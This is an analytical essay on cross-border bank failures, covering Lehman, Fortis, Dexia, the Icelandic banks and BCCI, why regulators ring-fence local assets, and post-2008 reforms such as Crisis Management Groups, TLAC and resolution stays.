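Derivatives made up a large part of the estimated loss. Lehman's trading partners owed it about $48 billion on them, and the estimate assumed that Lehman lost 70% of this, or about $34 billion. That fits reasonably well with what the American companies collected. By June 2010 they had brought in about $11.5 billion from derivatives and expected roughly $6 billion more, which would leave them about $30 billion short.

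But poor preparation caused only part of that shortfall, since markets also fell sharply and some trading partners exaggerated their losses. Fleming and Sarkar mention an alternative view that Lehman ultimately lost little on its derivatives because the court later overturned some inflated claims. The plan partly supports this view, with an estimate that only $10.3 billion of the $21.8 billion claimed by the thirty largest trading partners would be accepted. Some of the money was also transferred rather than destroyed, since a bank that paid Lehman too little kept the difference.

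Lehman's creditors could plausibly have lost tens of billions of dollars, but $75 billion is best treated as an upper estimate. The loss to the whole economy could have been smaller or larger, depending on how much trading partners gained and how much the sudden failure damaged other firms.

The division into separate national proceedings probably explains less than half of the $75 billion. LBSF and most of Lehman's other big derivatives companies were American and went through the same New York court as LBHI. Their trading partners could cancel contracts because LBHI, the guarantor, had failed, and could have done so even if Lehman had had no offices abroad.

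Fragmentation caused harm in other ways, through trapped client assets, missing data, duplicated legal work and money held back during disputes between Lehman companies. No published estimate separates these costs from the other costs. Better preparation would have reduced many of them too. Early on, in Accountancy Age's *Lehman sparks call to shield collapsed banks*, Lomas recommended that banks include a procedure for incoming administrators in their disaster recovery plans.

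## Why regulators hold on to local assets

Most of the regulators who tied up Lehman's assets in September 2008 were doing what their own laws required. Nobody had promised the German or Japanese authorities that money leaving the country would come back, and they would have to answer to their parliaments if local depositors lost money. Freezing assets can be sensible for each country, yet leave all of them worse off when they all do it.

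### Who regulators answer to

When a bank fails, according to Herring, a national authority might aim to protect domestic creditors, the deposit insurance fund, taxpayers or local jobs, or even to shield the country's other banks from foreign competition. He finds all of these aims, at least implicitly, in the laws and conduct of real authorities. The only aim he considers implausible is limiting the damage in every country where the bank does business.

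Governments rarely agree beforehand on how to share the losses. Before a failure, nobody knows how large the bill will be, so a promise to pay part of it is open-ended. A supervisor who expects foreigners to share the cost may also become less strict. After a failure, a host government can always argue that proper supervision by the home country would have prevented the losses. *The Cross-Border Challenge in Resolving Global Systemically Important Banks* (Carmassi and Herring, 2015) describes a legal obstacle to such agreements. Creditors can ask a local court to freeze assets, and a regulator cannot promise how the court will rule.

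Foreign regulators also tend to hear bad news late. A trader hides a loss in the hope of winning it back, the bank's managers put off telling their regulator, and the regulator puts off telling its counterparts abroad. The home regulator may hope to fix the problem quietly. It may also fear that a foreign regulator would be legally required to act on the news, or would leak it and start a run. Herring found that home supervisors had signed numerous agreements to share such information, but in every case he reviewed, they failed to share it in time.

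Host regulators have reason to distrust reassurances from a foreign bank and its home supervisor. On 8 October 2008 the Icelandic bank Kaupthing told Germany's BaFin that its German operation was assured of €400 million in cash, and Iceland's supervisor said Kaupthing would cover all German deposits. The next day Iceland took control of Kaupthing, and BaFin stopped the German branch's payments, according to the Basel Committee.

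A bank's home authority can also surprise those abroad by closing it. In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currencies, at 3:30 pm, after the day's payments in Germany had settled. It was 10:30 am in New York, where Herstatt still owed dollars for currencies it had bought, and its bank there stopped $620 million of payments. Herring (2003), in *International Financial Conglomerates*, reports that at least twelve banks had already paid their side of the trades and received nothing that day.

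Even regulators with the same information may act at different times, because countries use different legal triggers for intervention. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $97 billion, leaving capital of 3% of assets, and has not missed a payment. One country's law might require action once capital falls below 4% of assets, another's once debts exceed assets, and a third's once the bank misses a payment. Only the first regulator would have to act now.

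### A two-country game

Suppose a failing group has equal operations in two countries. It is worth 100 if both countries let its money move freely while officials sell it or wind it down. If either country freezes the local assets, the group is worth 70, because units elsewhere run out of cash and buyers lose interest. In each cell below, the first figure is what country A's claimants get and the second is what country B's get.

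| | B cooperates | B freezes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 50, 50 | 15, 55 |
| **A freezes** | 55, 15 | 35, 35 |

If B cooperates, A gets 55 by freezing and 50 by cooperating. If B freezes, A gets 35 by freezing and 15 by cooperating. Freezing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both freeze and get 35, when each could have had 50 if both had cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

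A country gains only 5 by freezing when the other cooperates, but loses 20 by cooperating when the other freezes. So a regulator who doesn't want to take advantage of anyone might still freeze for fear that the other will do it first.

Suppose a treaty now imposes a fine of 10 on any country that freezes local assets. A country that freezes alone gets 45, less than the 50 it would get if both cooperated, so two countries that trust each other will cooperate. But a country that expects the other to freeze does better by freezing too, because it gets 25 instead of 15. With these numbers, a country should cooperate only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will. The fine would have to exceed 20 before cooperation was best regardless of what the other country did.

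Private information can destroy that confidence. The home regulator usually learns of trouble first, and a host regulator that has heard nothing must guess whether the bank is sound or is already moving its cash to head office. A host that puts the chance of cooperation at only 60% will freeze local assets, even if the home regulator was going to cooperate. The Basel Committee considers ring-fencing particularly likely when a subsidiary or branch has sent its spare cash to a head office that may fail, as Lehman's companies had.

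Repeated dealings could encourage cooperation even without the fine. If a country that freezes assets once never gets cooperation from the other again, freezing gains it 5 now but loses it 15 in every later crisis (35 instead of 50). Cooperating is then worthwhile if each crisis has at least a 25% chance of being followed by another like it.

The next crisis could be decades away. If governments discount the future at 5% a year and crises are certain to recur every thirty years, the next one carries about 23% of the weight of the present one, which is slightly too little to sustain cooperation. Schoenmaker (2018), in *Resolution of international banks*, treats a banking crisis as close to a one-shot game because it is rare and the stakes are high. He points out that authorities have repeatedly set aside non-binding agreements when large sums were at stake. The discounting calculation is less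 pessimistic than his view, but it assumes that ministers care about a crisis their successors will have to deal with.

The game also changes when one country has most of the business. Suppose cooperation would give that country 80 and the smaller country 20. The larger country can't gain by freezing first, because a frozen group is worth only 70 in total. The smaller one might get 25 by freezing, which would leave the larger with 45. The larger country could offer the smaller one an extra 6 to cooperate, leaving them with 74 and 26. Both would be better off than after a freeze, provided the smaller country's regulator believed the money would arrive.

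A subsidiary that is a tiny part of its group can still matter greatly to its host country, because it may hold a large share of the deposits there. Herring expects the home country to have little reason to rescue such a subsidiary, while the host has strong reason to act but may lack the money or the powers. Carmassi and Herring add that countries differ in the quality of their supervisors, auditors and courts, so one authority may doubt that another could keep a promise even if it wanted to.

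### When sharing can work

In the simple game, freezing local assets is always a regulator's best choice. *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2019) analyses when national regulators would choose to cooperate, and compares two ways of dealing with a failing global bank. Under single point of entry, authorities recapitalise the group through its parent company, and countries share its loss-absorbing capital, the equity and debt that can bear losses. Under multiple point of entry, each country deals with its own subsidiary, using capital assigned to that subsidiary in advance.

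Sharing reserves is more efficient than holding them separately. Suppose a bank has subsidiaries in countries A and B, and either might lose 10 in a bad year, but never both at once. A shared reserve of 10, with 5 from each country, would cover a loss at either one. Separate reserves would have to total 20, with 10 in each country.

Bolton and Oehmke find that sharing can break down at two points. The first comes before any crisis, if one country expects to pay much more than it receives. Suppose country A's subsidiary has a 5% chance of needing the reserve each year and country B's has a 10% chance. On average, A pays B 0.5 a year and gets 0.25 back, a net loss of 0.25. Sharing also saves A from holding another 5 of capital, but if holding it would cost only 0.2 a year, A is better off alone and refuses to join.

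The second comes during the crisis. B's subsidiary has lost 10, and A's regulator now has to let A's 5 leave the country. It will let the money go if a break-up would cost A more than 5, perhaps because A's subsidiary depends on the group's computer systems. But if the losses were larger and A had to send 15, and a break-up would cost it only 8, A would keep the money. Regulators who expect this do better to choose multiple point of entry from the start.

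A bank's structure therefore affects how its regulators behave. Schoenmaker reads Bolton and Oehmke as showing that separate resolution suits decentralised banks, whose subsidiaries already run largely on their own. A break-up does more damage to a tightly integrated bank, which gives its regulators more reason to cooperate but also makes a failure to cooperate more harmful.

Lehman was tightly integrated, but once LBHI stopped paying, the outcome worth 100 was no longer available. Lehman's host regulators were deciding how to divide what was left.

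### Fortis and Dexia

The best test of the theory came two weeks later, when two banks with large operations in Belgium needed rescuing within days of each other. Governments split up one and jointly supported the other.

Fortis was a banking and insurance group with major businesses in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 2007 it joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Fortis paid €24 billion for its share, when its own market value was about €40 billion. By 24 September 2008 other banks had almost stopped lending to it, and large depositors were leaving.

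Herring remarks that the three countries had as good a basis for cooperation as any three. Yet even in their first rescue, each put money into its own national bank rather than the group as a whole. Belgium put €4.7 billion into the Belgian bank, the Netherlands €4.0 billion into the Dutch one and Luxembourg €2.5 billion into the Luxembourg one. The run continued, and Belgium's central bank had to keep lending Fortis huge sums.

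In the second round, the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses, including the ABN AMRO share, for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over almost all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75% of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. Shareholders went to court because nobody had asked for their approval. The sale to BNP Paribas was renegotiated and closed only in May 2009.

Fortis partly supports the theory. Long cooperation between the countries did not keep the group together, and once the first rescue had failed, each government concentrated on the part that mattered most to its own economy. The Basel Committee adds that Dutch and Belgian supervisors had shared information for years and still disagreed about how serious and urgent the situation was. But the Dutch government paid for what it took, rather than simply freezing assets and leaving Belgium with the losses. It also replaced about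 €50 billion of funding that the Belgian bank had been providing to the Dutch one. Herring thinks the break-up raised the cost of the rescue, but depositors in all three countries kept a working bank.

Dexia was formed in 1996 by the merger of a Belgian and a French bank, and had a large business in Luxembourg. It had funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and its American insurance subsidiary was in trouble. On 30 September 2008 it raised €6.4 billion in new capital. Public and private investors put in €3 billion from Belgium and €3 billion from France, and the state of Luxembourg put in €376 million. On 9 October the three governments agreed to guarantee Dexia's borrowing together, with Belgium covering 60.5% of any loss, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%.

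The Basel Committee explains that the governments based these shares roughly on who owned Dexia. Public bodies and municipalities had held significant stakes since before the crisis, so the governments already had a formula, as well as public investors who would lose money if the group broke up. The governments dealing with Fortis had no such formula, and its Dutch businesses were recent or separate enough to split off. A guarantee is also easier to agree on than a capital injection, because nobody has to pay at first.

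These explanations fit Bolton and Oehmke's two conditions well, but with only two cases, a fit is easy to find after the event. Dexia's rescue also proved temporary. The group broke up in October 2011, when Belgium bought the Belgian bank, although the three states again shared guarantees for what remained.

### Iceland and its depositors abroad

Iceland's three big banks had grown to about ten times the size of the country's economy, and all three failed in the same week of October 2008. One, Landsbanki, had taken more than £4 billion from British savers through internet accounts called Icesave. It ran these accounts through a branch, so under European rules Iceland was responsible for supervising the bank's solvency and insuring the deposits. The British authorities had no power to check whether Landsbanki was sound.

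On 6 October Iceland's parliament passed an emergency law that let the government create new banks and move domestic deposits and loans into them. The foreign branches stayed with the failed banks. Icelandic customers could carry on banking as usual, while customers abroad had a claim on whatever was left. Britain then froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under an anti-terrorism statute that also covered threats to the British economy.

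Herring concludes that host countries should not rely on an understanding, or even a treaty, to control what a home government does in a crisis, and that Iceland's example may encourage them to "ring-fence first and negotiate later". He also thinks Iceland broke the European rules on deposit insurance, but the EFTA Court, which hears such cases against Iceland, ruled in Iceland's favour in January 2013.

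Iceland is an extreme case of Bolton and Oehmke's second condition. Treating foreign and domestic depositors equally would have required a transfer that was enormous for a country of about 300,000 people, and Iceland had much less to lose by refusing. A stronger promise beforehand would probably have made little difference, because Iceland could not have raised the money.

Kaupthing, the largest of the three, is an example of how damage can spread from one country to another. Its British subsidiary, Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, lost depositors' confidence and went into administration on 8 October. Britain paid to move the subsidiary's internet deposits to another bank and promised to protect its other retail customers. But the subsidiary owned a bank in the Isle of Man, a self-governing island in the Irish Sea, and that bank had placed about half its assets with its parent in London.

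About 10,000 depositors had £840 million in the Manx bank. According to the Basel Committee, only about £100 million of this was still on the island, and more than £590 million was stuck in Britain. The island's government offered up to £150 million in partial compensation, equal to 7.5% of its annual output. The British authorities had acted to protect their own depositors, not to target the island, and an ordinary insolvency procedure then tied up the Manx bank's money.

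Other host countries protected local savers without waiting for Iceland or freezing the remaining assets. Sweden's central bank lent to Kaupthing's Swedish subsidiary, and Finnish banks financed the repayment of €100 million to depositors in Finland. The sums were small enough for each country to manage, but in some other countries they were not.

### New York's older precedent

American regulators had been protecting local creditors in this way for decades. In March 1980 Argentina's central bank ordered the liquidation of Banco de Intercambio Regional. New York's Superintendent of Banks took possession of the bank's New York branch the same day (Gatto, 1985, *Branches, Subsidiaries and Foreign Bank Insolvency*).

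The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was a much larger case. It had 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, and its managers had arranged BCCI so that nobody could supervise all of it. Luxembourg had chartered one of its two main banks but did not want to be the lead regulator, because BCCI did no banking there. It asked the Bank of England to take the role, since BCCI's managers worked in London, but the Bank of England refused to be responsible for a worldwide bank it had not chartered. In 1987 supervisors from eight countries formed a group to share information about BCCI, but the group proved inadequate.

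In January 1991, as a precaution, New York State ordered BCCI's New York office to hold assets within the state's reach worth at least 120% of what the office owed to outsiders. When regulators closed BCCI that July, the New York creditors recovered everything they were owed, while most depositors elsewhere faced years of international insolvency proceedings.

The New York ring-fence worked as intended for the creditors it protected. It probably did not cause BCCI's failure, because the bank's auditor had found massive fraud and there was already a large loss. New York's order mainly kept its own creditors from sharing in that loss.

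American authorities were also less selfish than this suggests. Federal prosecutors used racketeering law to seize BCCI's assets across the United States, and most of the proceeds went to victims of the collapse worldwide. Foreign authorities resented being bypassed, but Herring judges that the prosecution substantially increased the amount available to creditors.

### For and against ring-fencing

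The members of the Basel Committee who defended ring-fencing had a reason beyond national self-interest, which is that it encourages closer supervision. A host authority that expects to rely on local assets has a strong reason to check that they exceed local debts, and to act early if they don't. New York's order to BCCI is an example. Supervision was much less intense in most other places, where regulators expected to share in one worldwide pool of assets. The threat of ring-fencing abroad also puts pressure on the home authority to deal with a weak bank before host authorities act.

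It is also fair for those who pay for rescues to have some control over the assets. At the height of the crisis, the United States, Britain and the euro area committed over $14 trillion to support their banks, according to Carmassi and Herring. A finance minister who must ask voters for that much money cannot easily explain why the failed bank's local assets have just gone abroad.

Ring-fencing can also make local units sturdier. The international banks BBVA, HSBC and Santander organise themselves as networks of subsidiaries that hold their own capital and raise money locally, and they regard this as a strength. A subsidiary funded this way would not have run out of cash overnight as LBIE did. And because regulators are likely to keep local assets in a crisis whatever they have promised, clear rules made in advance at least let banks and creditors plan for it.

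Other committee members warned that ring-fencing could cause further failures. In the earlier example, if A freezes its half of the shared reserve, B's subsidiary has only 5 to cover its loss of 10 and fails, although the group had enough to save it. Creditors in country A could then lose any money that B's subsidiary owed them. Carmassi and Herring point out that managing cash centrally makes a bank more flexible in normal times, but that a freeze removes this flexibility when the bank most needs it.

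Ring-fencing protects a host country's depositors by stopping money from leaving the local subsidiary, but it may discourage parent banks from sending money to their subsidiaries in future. During the financial crisis, foreign parents supported their subsidiaries in the Baltic states and Portugal, while ring-fencing affected an Italian bank's subsidiary in Germany and Austrian banks with subsidiaries in Eastern Europe (Lóránth, Segura and Zeng, 2023).

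The cost of ring-fencing in normal times is easier to measure. *Bankers Without Borders* (Makarova, Ilyina and colleagues, 2010) simulated how a wave of bad loans in central, eastern and southern Europe would affect 25 large European banking groups with subsidiaries in the region. Under stricter forms of ring-fencing, the groups needed substantially larger capital buffers at the parent, the subsidiaries or both. Banks pay for that capital every year, and they may pass the cost on to customers or leave smaller countries.

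The evidence that ring-fencing spreads stress is decent but incomplete. The simulation shows that separate reserves have to be larger, but not that a freeze has brought down a sound bank. In the cases here, regulators froze assets when a group was already failing, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the freeze caused. The Manx depositors are the clearest victims, but even they lost access to their money through an insolvency, not a freeze order.

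The effects of ring-fencing depend largely on its timing. A requirement known in advance, like New York's 120% rule, costs a bank money each year but gives everyone time to adjust. An unexpected freeze during a crisis avoids that annual cost but can leave another country's subsidiary short of cash within hours. The defenders' best arguments, that ring-fencing is predictable and makes local units sturdier, apply to advance requirements but hardly at all to sudden freezes. The committee recommended a middle course in which countries expect and prepare for ring-fencing while improving their ability to keep essential services running across borders.

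D'Hulster and Ötker-Robe (2015) found in *Ring-fencing cross-border banks* that a growing number of supervisors, in both home and host countries, were resorting to territorial measures. These included higher capital ratios, limits on dividends and cash movements, and sometimes orders to turn branches into subsidiaries.

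## Crisis Management Groups and funds placed abroad in advance

The Basel Committee chose its middle course in March 2010. It expected countries to ring-fence again, partly because it thought governments were unlikely to agree soon on how to share the cost of failed banks. It wanted regulators to be able to move a failing bank's business into a temporary "bridge" bank, and to delay the clauses that let trading partners cancel contracts. It also wanted them to plan for each large bank's failure in advance, and to consider higher capital requirements for banks too complicated to wind down.

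The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, adopted an international standard in October 2011 that incorporates many of these ideas. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed it the following month. The latest edition is *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The FSB has added guidance since 2011, but the twelve "attributes" have not changed.

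### What the standard asks of each country

Each country should have an authority that can take over any financial firm whose failure could endanger the system, including its parent company. No American authority had that power over LBHI. The authority should step in before the firm's debts exceed its assets. It can then sell the business, set up a bridge bank, or carry out a bail-in, which means writing down the firm's debts or turning them into shares so that investors rather than taxpayers rebuild its capital. Creditors who do worse than they would have in an ordinary liquidation should get compensation. Clients should quickly regain access to cash that the firm kept separate for them. The standard suggests seven days, but many of LBIE's clients waited years.

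Under other attributes, which deal with foreign firms, a country's law should strongly encourage its authority to cooperate with those of other countries, and should not trigger action automatically because another country has opened proceedings. The law should not discriminate between creditors by nationality or by where their claims are payable. Japan's 2008 order to Lehman, which protected everyone except overseas creditors, would be hard to reconcile with that rule, and so would New York's treatment of BCCI.

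However, the standard lets a host authority act alone in exceptional cases, if the home country is doing nothing or is neglecting the host's financial stability. The host should notify and consult the home authority first, but it decides for itself whether the case is exceptional. So a regulator in BaFin's position in September 2008 could probably still justify a freeze.

### Who sits on a Crisis Management Group

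Each year the FSB lists the global systemically important banks, which are those it considers most dangerous to let fail. Under the standard, the home authority and main host authorities of each bank should maintain a Crisis Management Group (CMG) to plan for that bank's failure. A CMG should include supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit insurers, but only from countries where the bank has a unit that is material to its resolution.

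Finance ministries are often absent from Crisis Management Groups (CMGs). The FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021), which draws on a survey of authorities in twelve jurisdictions, found that CMGs generally include resolution authorities and supervisors, but only some include central banks, deposit insurers or ministries. The home authority usually plans separately how to involve its own ministry. This could matter a great deal, because the officials who know the plan may not be the ones who decide whether to follow it. It was Paulson who refused public money for Lehman, and governments that divided up Fortis.

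Every CMG meets at least once a year, often for a full day, and many hold extra calls on single topics. The bank usually attends part of the meeting to present its progress. Some CMGs then ask it to leave while they discuss the presentation, and call it back for questions. During the pandemic the groups met online. The FSB thought this worked well because many of the officials had already met in person and trusted each other. It recommended meeting in person at least once a year.

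### What the members promise each other

Each CMG should have a cooperation agreement for its bank. The home authority promises to warn the others "without undue delay" if the bank gets into difficulty, to lead the planning, and to try to avoid actions that could destabilise the bank's units in other countries. The host authorities promise to give similar warnings about local units and not to pre-empt the home authority's resolution, but they reserve the right to act on their own if the home authority does not act effectively.

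Herring found that home supervisors had broken similar promises of warning in the past, and this promise leaves them much the same discretion. A home regulator that hopes to fix a problem quietly over the weekend can easily persuade itself that waiting until Monday is not undue delay.

By 2021 most CMGs had signed an agreement, and the rest were meeting and exchanging information without one. An agreement must state whether it is legally binding. Agencies have also signed broader agreements that do not concern a particular bank. Mondaq's *Single Resolution Board and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Sign Cooperation Arrangement* describes an expressly non-binding agreement from December 2017 between the EU's resolution authority for large banks and the American FDIC.

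Nothing else in the system binds a state either. The FSB's charter says that its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. Authorities do not have to carry out a resolution plan, even one that a CMG has discussed for years, and the FSB says they may choose a different strategy when the bank fails. Herring describes CMGs as the latest in a series of voluntary arrangements, and in 2014 he considered it an open question whether they would work in a crisis.

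A Crisis Management Group can still help by making each regulator more confident that the others will cooperate. But as in the two-country game, that confidence won't prevent a freeze if each country does better by freezing assets whatever the other does.

### Assessing and rehearsing a failure

CMGs also coordinate assessments of whether their bank is "resolvable". Under the standard, resolution must be feasible, meaning that the authorities have the legal powers and the practical ability to keep critical services running. It must also be credible, meaning that using those powers would not do unacceptable damage to the economy. For example, selling a bank's entire trading portfolio within a week might be feasible, but the plan would not be credible if such a quick sale would crash the market.

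Assessors ask which company in the group performs each important function, how many guarantees the companies have given each other, and whether records and computer systems would remain usable if the group split up. Asking these questions would have exposed most of LBIE's weaknesses well before 2008. If the answers are bad, the authorities should be able to make the bank change its structure or business practices. This may be the most valuable part of the process, because a simpler bank with better records is easier to wind down even if the regulators stop cooperating.

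The home authority reports on its own country's banks in these assessments every two years. It has some reason to be generous, since a bad report on a bank also reflects badly on its regulator. Discussion within the CMG is the main check on this.

CMGs use exercises to test both the bank and the authorities. Tests of the bank range from reading its paperwork to a full "fire drill" based on a fictional crisis. They might check whether the bank can value its assets over a weekend or keep its access to payment systems. In 2021 banks also had to report to their CMGs how much spare loss-absorbing money they held.

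Tests of the authorities cover who decides what, when, and with what information. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, held a workshop in 2019 on whether spare cash could move between a bank's units in different countries. In 2020 it ran a fictional crisis so that regulators could explain what would drive their decisions about funds held in subsidiaries. Several CMGs were writing joint playbooks, but in 2021 most had not tested them. According to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), many jurisdictions had run exercises on cash, valuation and communication by 2025, some of them with foreign authorities.

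An exercise can show that an approval takes three days when the plan allows one, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a finance minister would let real money leave the country.

### Resolving only the parent

Other reforms are meant to make cooperation easier, so that less depends on trust. The most ambitious is single point of entry, which the FDIC and the Bank of England proposed jointly. The home authority puts only the parent company into resolution. The parent absorbs the subsidiaries' losses and passes them on to its own shareholders and bondholders. The subsidiaries stay open, pay their debts and keep their licences, so no foreign court needs to open a proceeding.

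Under single point of entry, a host authority mostly has to leave a working company alone. This is easier to defend to a parliament than letting money leave a failing local company for the benefit of creditors abroad, as cooperation would have required in 2008.

It requires a very different parent from LBHI, which held the group's cash and guaranteed its derivatives. Some banks now have what five financial trade associations (TCH, SIFMA, ABA, FSR and IIB) call a "clean" holding company. Such a company sells shares and long-term bonds to investors but has no short-term outside debt and no financial contracts of its own, so nobody depends on it for immediate payment.

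The alternative, multiple point of entry, suits banks such as Santander and BBVA, whose subsidiaries already raise their own money. According to Mondaq's *Resolution of G-SIBs*, such a bank can contain two or more "resolution groups". The authorities resolve each group separately, so a host authority doesn't have to rely on money from abroad, but the groups may still share staff and computer systems.

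### Money that can absorb losses

A bail-in works only if the bank has enough debt that can safely take losses. If most of its debts are deposits, writing them down would cause the panic that resolution is meant to avoid. In November 2015 the FSB therefore set a minimum for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), the shares and debt that authorities can write down or convert in a resolution. The standard took effect in January 2019. The parent must have TLAC worth 16% to 18% of the group's risk-weighted assets, according to GlobalCapital's *Years in the making, TLAC is still less than a plan*. Risk-weighting counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, so $100 lent to a company might count in full while $100 of government bonds counts as nothing.

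Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) gives bondholders more reason to watch a bank, and to charge it more if it takes risks, because they expect to lose money if it fails. Governments also have less need to argue with each other about whose taxpayers should pay, because they can make bondholders pay.

But if the parent holds all this money at home, a host authority still has to trust it to send some abroad when a local subsidiary makes a loss. The FSB's answer is internal TLAC, the shares and loss-absorbing debt that important foreign subsidiaries issue to their parent in exchange for money in advance. The FSB explains that if a subsidiary then loses heavily, writing down that debt passes the loss to the parent, and the subsidiary does not have to enter resolution. Three financial industry associations, BPI, GFMA and IIF, give the required amount of internal TLAC as 75% to 90% of what the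 subsidiary would need if it stood alone.

Suppose a bank has one subsidiary at home and one abroad, each with $100 billion of assets that all count in full. At 18%, each would need $18 billion of TLAC if it stood alone. The parent has raised $10 billion from shareholders and $26 billion from bondholders, for a total of $36 billion. It has put $15 billion into each subsidiary, $5 billion as shares and $10 billion as a loan that can take losses. That is 83% of the stand-alone amount. The parent keeps the remaining $6 billion in government bonds as a surplus it can send to either subsidiary.

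The foreign subsidiary now loses $12 billion. The table shows what happens, in billions of dollars.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After resolution of the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign subsidiary** | | | |
| Assets | 100 | 88 | 94 |
| Owed to depositors and other outsiders | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Owed to the parent | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shareholders' equity | 5 | −7 | 9 |
| **Parent** | | | |
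| Investment in the home subsidiary | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Investment in the foreign subsidiary | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Surplus | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Owed to bondholders | 26 | 26 | 10 |
| Shareholders' equity | 10 | −2 | 14 |

The loss wipes out the subsidiary's $5 billion of equity and leaves it $7 billion short. Cancelling the parent's $10 billion loan to the subsidiary covers the shortfall and leaves $3 billion of equity. The parent then adds its $6 billion surplus, which brings the subsidiary's equity to $9 billion. The subsidiary still owes outsiders the full $85 billion and has stayed open throughout.

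The parent's investments are now worth only $24 billion, but it owes its bondholders $26 billion. The home authority puts the parent into resolution. The old shareholders lose everything, the bondholders lose $2 billion, and $14 billion of their remaining claims become shares. Investors in the parent have borne the whole $12 billion loss. The group still has to raise new TLAC, since it has only $24 billion left.

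Without internal TLAC, the subsidiary might have borrowed that $10 billion from outsiders, while the parent kept the same amount at home. The subsidiary would then have needed $16 billion from the parent, instead of $6 billion, to end up with $9 billion of equity. Internal TLAC therefore makes it less risky for the host authority to wait for the home authority to act, and gives it less reason to freeze assets first. The home authority has also lost much of its ability to keep the money for its own country.

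A host might reasonably ask for the full $18 billion. But if the home authority did the same, the parent would have no surplus. Suppose the foreign subsidiary lost $20 billion. Under the first arrangement, it could draw on its own $15 billion and the parent's $6 billion and just survive. With separate reserves of $18 billion, it would fail even though the group had $18 billion unused in the other country. The 75% to 90% range is a compromise between giving hosts money they can control and keeping the efficiency of a shared reserve.

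GlobalCapital reported that the FSB expected hosts to stay within the range but would not stop them from asking for more. The five trade associations warned that excessive demands from hosts would themselves obstruct resolution. This warning serves banks' interest in holding less TLAC in each country, but the arithmetic supports it.

GlobalCapital also complained that the standard gave no detail where countries were most likely to disagree. In July 2017 the FSB published principles on the size of internal TLAC, what should trigger a write-down, and how home and host authorities should coordinate (FSB 2017). The law firm Davis Polk still found them "something of a disappointment". It thought the FSB had missed a chance to propose ways of assuring hosts that a parent would use its spare assets to recapitalise foreign subsidiaries. In the example, hosts would still have to trust the parent to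 provide the last $6 billion.

### Stopping the rush to cancel contracts

In 2008 Lehman's trading partners had good reason to cancel their derivatives quickly, because prices were moving and others were cancelling. Under the FSB's standard, a bank's entry into resolution should not by itself let its trading partners cancel as long as the bank keeps paying. If their contracts would still let them cancel, the resolution authority should be able to impose a stay, which bans cancelling for up to about two business days.

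The authority can use that time to move the failed bank's contracts to a sound bank or a bridge bank. It must move all of the contracts with a given partner under the same netting agreement, or none of them. Otherwise it could transfer six swaps that are profitable for the failed bank and leave the partner with claims on that bank for four unprofitable ones. When the stay ends, partners may cancel any contracts the authority has not moved.

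A stay takes away the advantage of cancelling contracts first. If the bank has new capital by the time the stay ends, its trading partners may no longer want to cancel. But the bank must still make payments and deliver collateral during the stay, and if it fails to, they can cancel at once. A stay would therefore have done little for LBIE, which had no cash on the first morning.

One country's ban may also not bind another country's courts. English and American judges gave opposite rulings on the same Lehman contract. The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) recommend laws that recognise foreign resolutions, but treat clauses in contracts as critical until countries pass such laws. In 2015, the derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, produced standard clauses in which the parties agree to respect stays under foreign resolution regimes. Davis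 Polk credits these clauses with helping to remove a material obstacle to resolving a global bank. Agreeing in advance helps because a firm signs before it knows whether it will want to cancel.

### Keeping shared services running

To avoid the kind of negotiations that LBIE's administrators faced, resolution authorities should now be able to order companies in the same group to keep serving a failed unit or its buyer. Banks should also have service contracts that stay in force during a resolution and that a new owner can take over. Under such a contract, the company that controls a computer system can no longer get better terms by refusing access or threatening to.

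An authority can usually compel only companies within its own country, so a subsidiary whose systems run elsewhere depends on its service contract and its ability to pay. For this reason, some home authorities have considered joint tests with host authorities of services provided from another country. Under the standard, authorities should also consider whether a bank should put critical functions into separate companies that could keep operating if the rest of the group failed. Single point of entry reduces the problem because the subsidiaries stay in one group and the systems don't have to be divided immediately.

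### Where things stood in January 2026

The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report, published on 21 January 2026, covers its tenth round of assessments, which included 29 global banks. The banks' Crisis Management Groups were broadly satisfied, especially with how much loss-absorbing capacity the banks held at the parent and in foreign subsidiaries. The banks had also tested more of their plans, and some could now report their cash position in less than two days. That is an improvement, but the directors of Lehman's London-based subsidiary had only about six hours between their parent company's warning and its bankruptcy filing.

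The FSB found that cash in foreign currencies was still a critical issue. Cancelling a bond reduces what a bank owes but brings in no new money, so a bank can have plenty of capital after a bail-in and still be unable to make its payments. Suppose a European bank completes its bail-in on Sunday and has to pay $20 billion in New York on Monday. The European Central Bank cannot create dollars, and the Federal Reserve, which can, might not want to lend them to a foreign bank that has just failed. Home and host authorities had not fully settled who should cover such a gap, and the amount of detail they shared about funding varied from one Crisis Management Group to another.

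Bail-in was also proving difficult across borders. A global bank sells its bonds to investors in many countries, and turning them into shares over a weekend may break securities laws that normally require weeks of paperwork. Foreign courts have to accept that the home authority has cancelled the debt, and exchanges and settlement systems have to process the change. The FSB has set up a task force, chaired by an FDIC official, to work on these problems.

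Not every country has the necessary powers. In September 2025, Brazil, South Korea and Türkiye were still developing bail-in laws, and the powers of China and Singapore generally did not cover senior debt. The FSB relies largely on countries' own reports, and warns that having a legal power does not mean that a resolution will work. FSB (2026) announced plans for that year to review how governments lend to banks in resolution, collect good practice on funding, and begin a strategic review of the FSB's crisis work, but no major new standards for banks.

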